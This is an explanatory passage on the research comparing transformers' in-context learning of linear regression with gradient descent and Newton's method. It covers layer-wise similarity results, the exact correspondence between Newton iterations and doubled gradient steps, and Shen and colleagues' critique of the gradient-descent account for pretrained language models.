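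The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts with 20 features and up to 40 examples. To see how its predictions developed, they fitted a separate readout to every layer. For each layer, they then found the number of steps at which each algorithm's prediction errors were most similar to the layer's, measured by cosine similarity. They repeated the comparison with implied weights.

| | Newton's method | Gradient descent |
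|---|---|---|
| Best-matching steps, layer 7 | About 14 | About 200 |
| Best-matching steps, layer 9 | About 20 | About 900 |
| Similarity of errors, layer 12 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Similarity of implied weights, layer 12 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

At the final layer, the transformer matches Newton's method slightly better on errors and gradient descent slightly better on weights, so this layer doesn't show which algorithm it resembles more. Both algorithms converge to least squares, so a transformer that gets close to least squares will resemble both. The argument for Newton's method depends on how fast the transformer improves from layer to layer. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth.

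Similarity of errors is also a lenient measure. When a prompt has fewer examples than features, the examples don't determine part of $w$, and all the algorithms miss that part. In this setup, an algorithm that always predicts zero would have a similarity of about 0.49 with least squares.

The transformer's first layer shows the same effect. Its errors had a similarity of 0.51 with those of Newton's method run for 20 or more iterations, but its implied weights had a similarity of only about 0.01.

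Two further results support the second-order account. When the data varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still performed like Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had on evenly spread data. The researchers also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the examples one at a time. Its errors were most similar to those of gradient descent using one example at a time (0.954, against 0.920 for Newton's method), so the measure can distinguish different kinds of learner.

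Even so, the evidence doesn't show that the transformer uses Newton's method specifically. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations with $k+8$ layers. A 12-layer transformer built this way could carry out only four, while the trained one matched about 21, so the trained one must be doing something else. They claim only that it approximates some second-order method. They also mention a later variant of gradient descent that converges equally fast, and GD++ already corrects for curvature, so part of the dispute is about what counts as gradient descent.

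### Can matching behaviour identify the algorithm?

In the small example, Newton's values of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992 are exactly those of gradient descent after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. This holds for any number of features. If Newton's method starts from $M_0=\eta I$, and gradient descent uses the update $\hat w\leftarrow\hat w+\eta X^\top(y-X\hat w)$, then

$$I-M_kS=(I-\eta S)^{2^k},$$

which means that $k$ Newton iterations give the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps. Fu and colleagues start Newton's method from a multiple of $S$ instead, so the equality is not exact in their experiment.

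The two algorithms can thus have identical predictions and explanations for every prompt and query, which is another counterexample to the assumption that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence from inside the network, such as its parameters, its activations or its progress per layer. Progress per layer distinguishes the algorithms only if one layer can't make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

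Work from 2026 has added more candidate algorithms. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that calculating the exact least-squares solution requires division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows that a transformer without softmax can approximate such a solution directly for a simple regression task. For logistic regression, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes a variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradient before each step.

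### Pretrained language models

All these transformers were trained on regression prompts. Language models instead learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerges from that training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that language models don't necessarily run gradient descent just because a transformer can.

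One of their arguments is that the order of the examples affects a language model's predictions but not those of ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. This rules out exact equivalence between the two, and would also rule it out for least squares and Newton's method, but an approximate match is still possible. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time do depend on order, but in the experiments they were much less sensitive to it than the language model was.

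Shen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on four text classification tasks. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or used the same examples to update the model's parameters by gradient descent. The two methods differed in which words the model gave the highest probabilities, and in-context learning was usually more accurate. On news articles, for instance, gradient descent reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

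This is good evidence that learning from a prompt differs from retraining the whole model on the same examples. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that gradient descent operates on a small model represented inside the network. The researchers tried to approximate this by updating one set of parameters in a single layer, and again found a gap, but they could not search all possible internal models.

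Shen and colleagues also point out that some of the constructed parameter matrices are over 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's are far less sparse. This difference does not rule out the equivalence, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.
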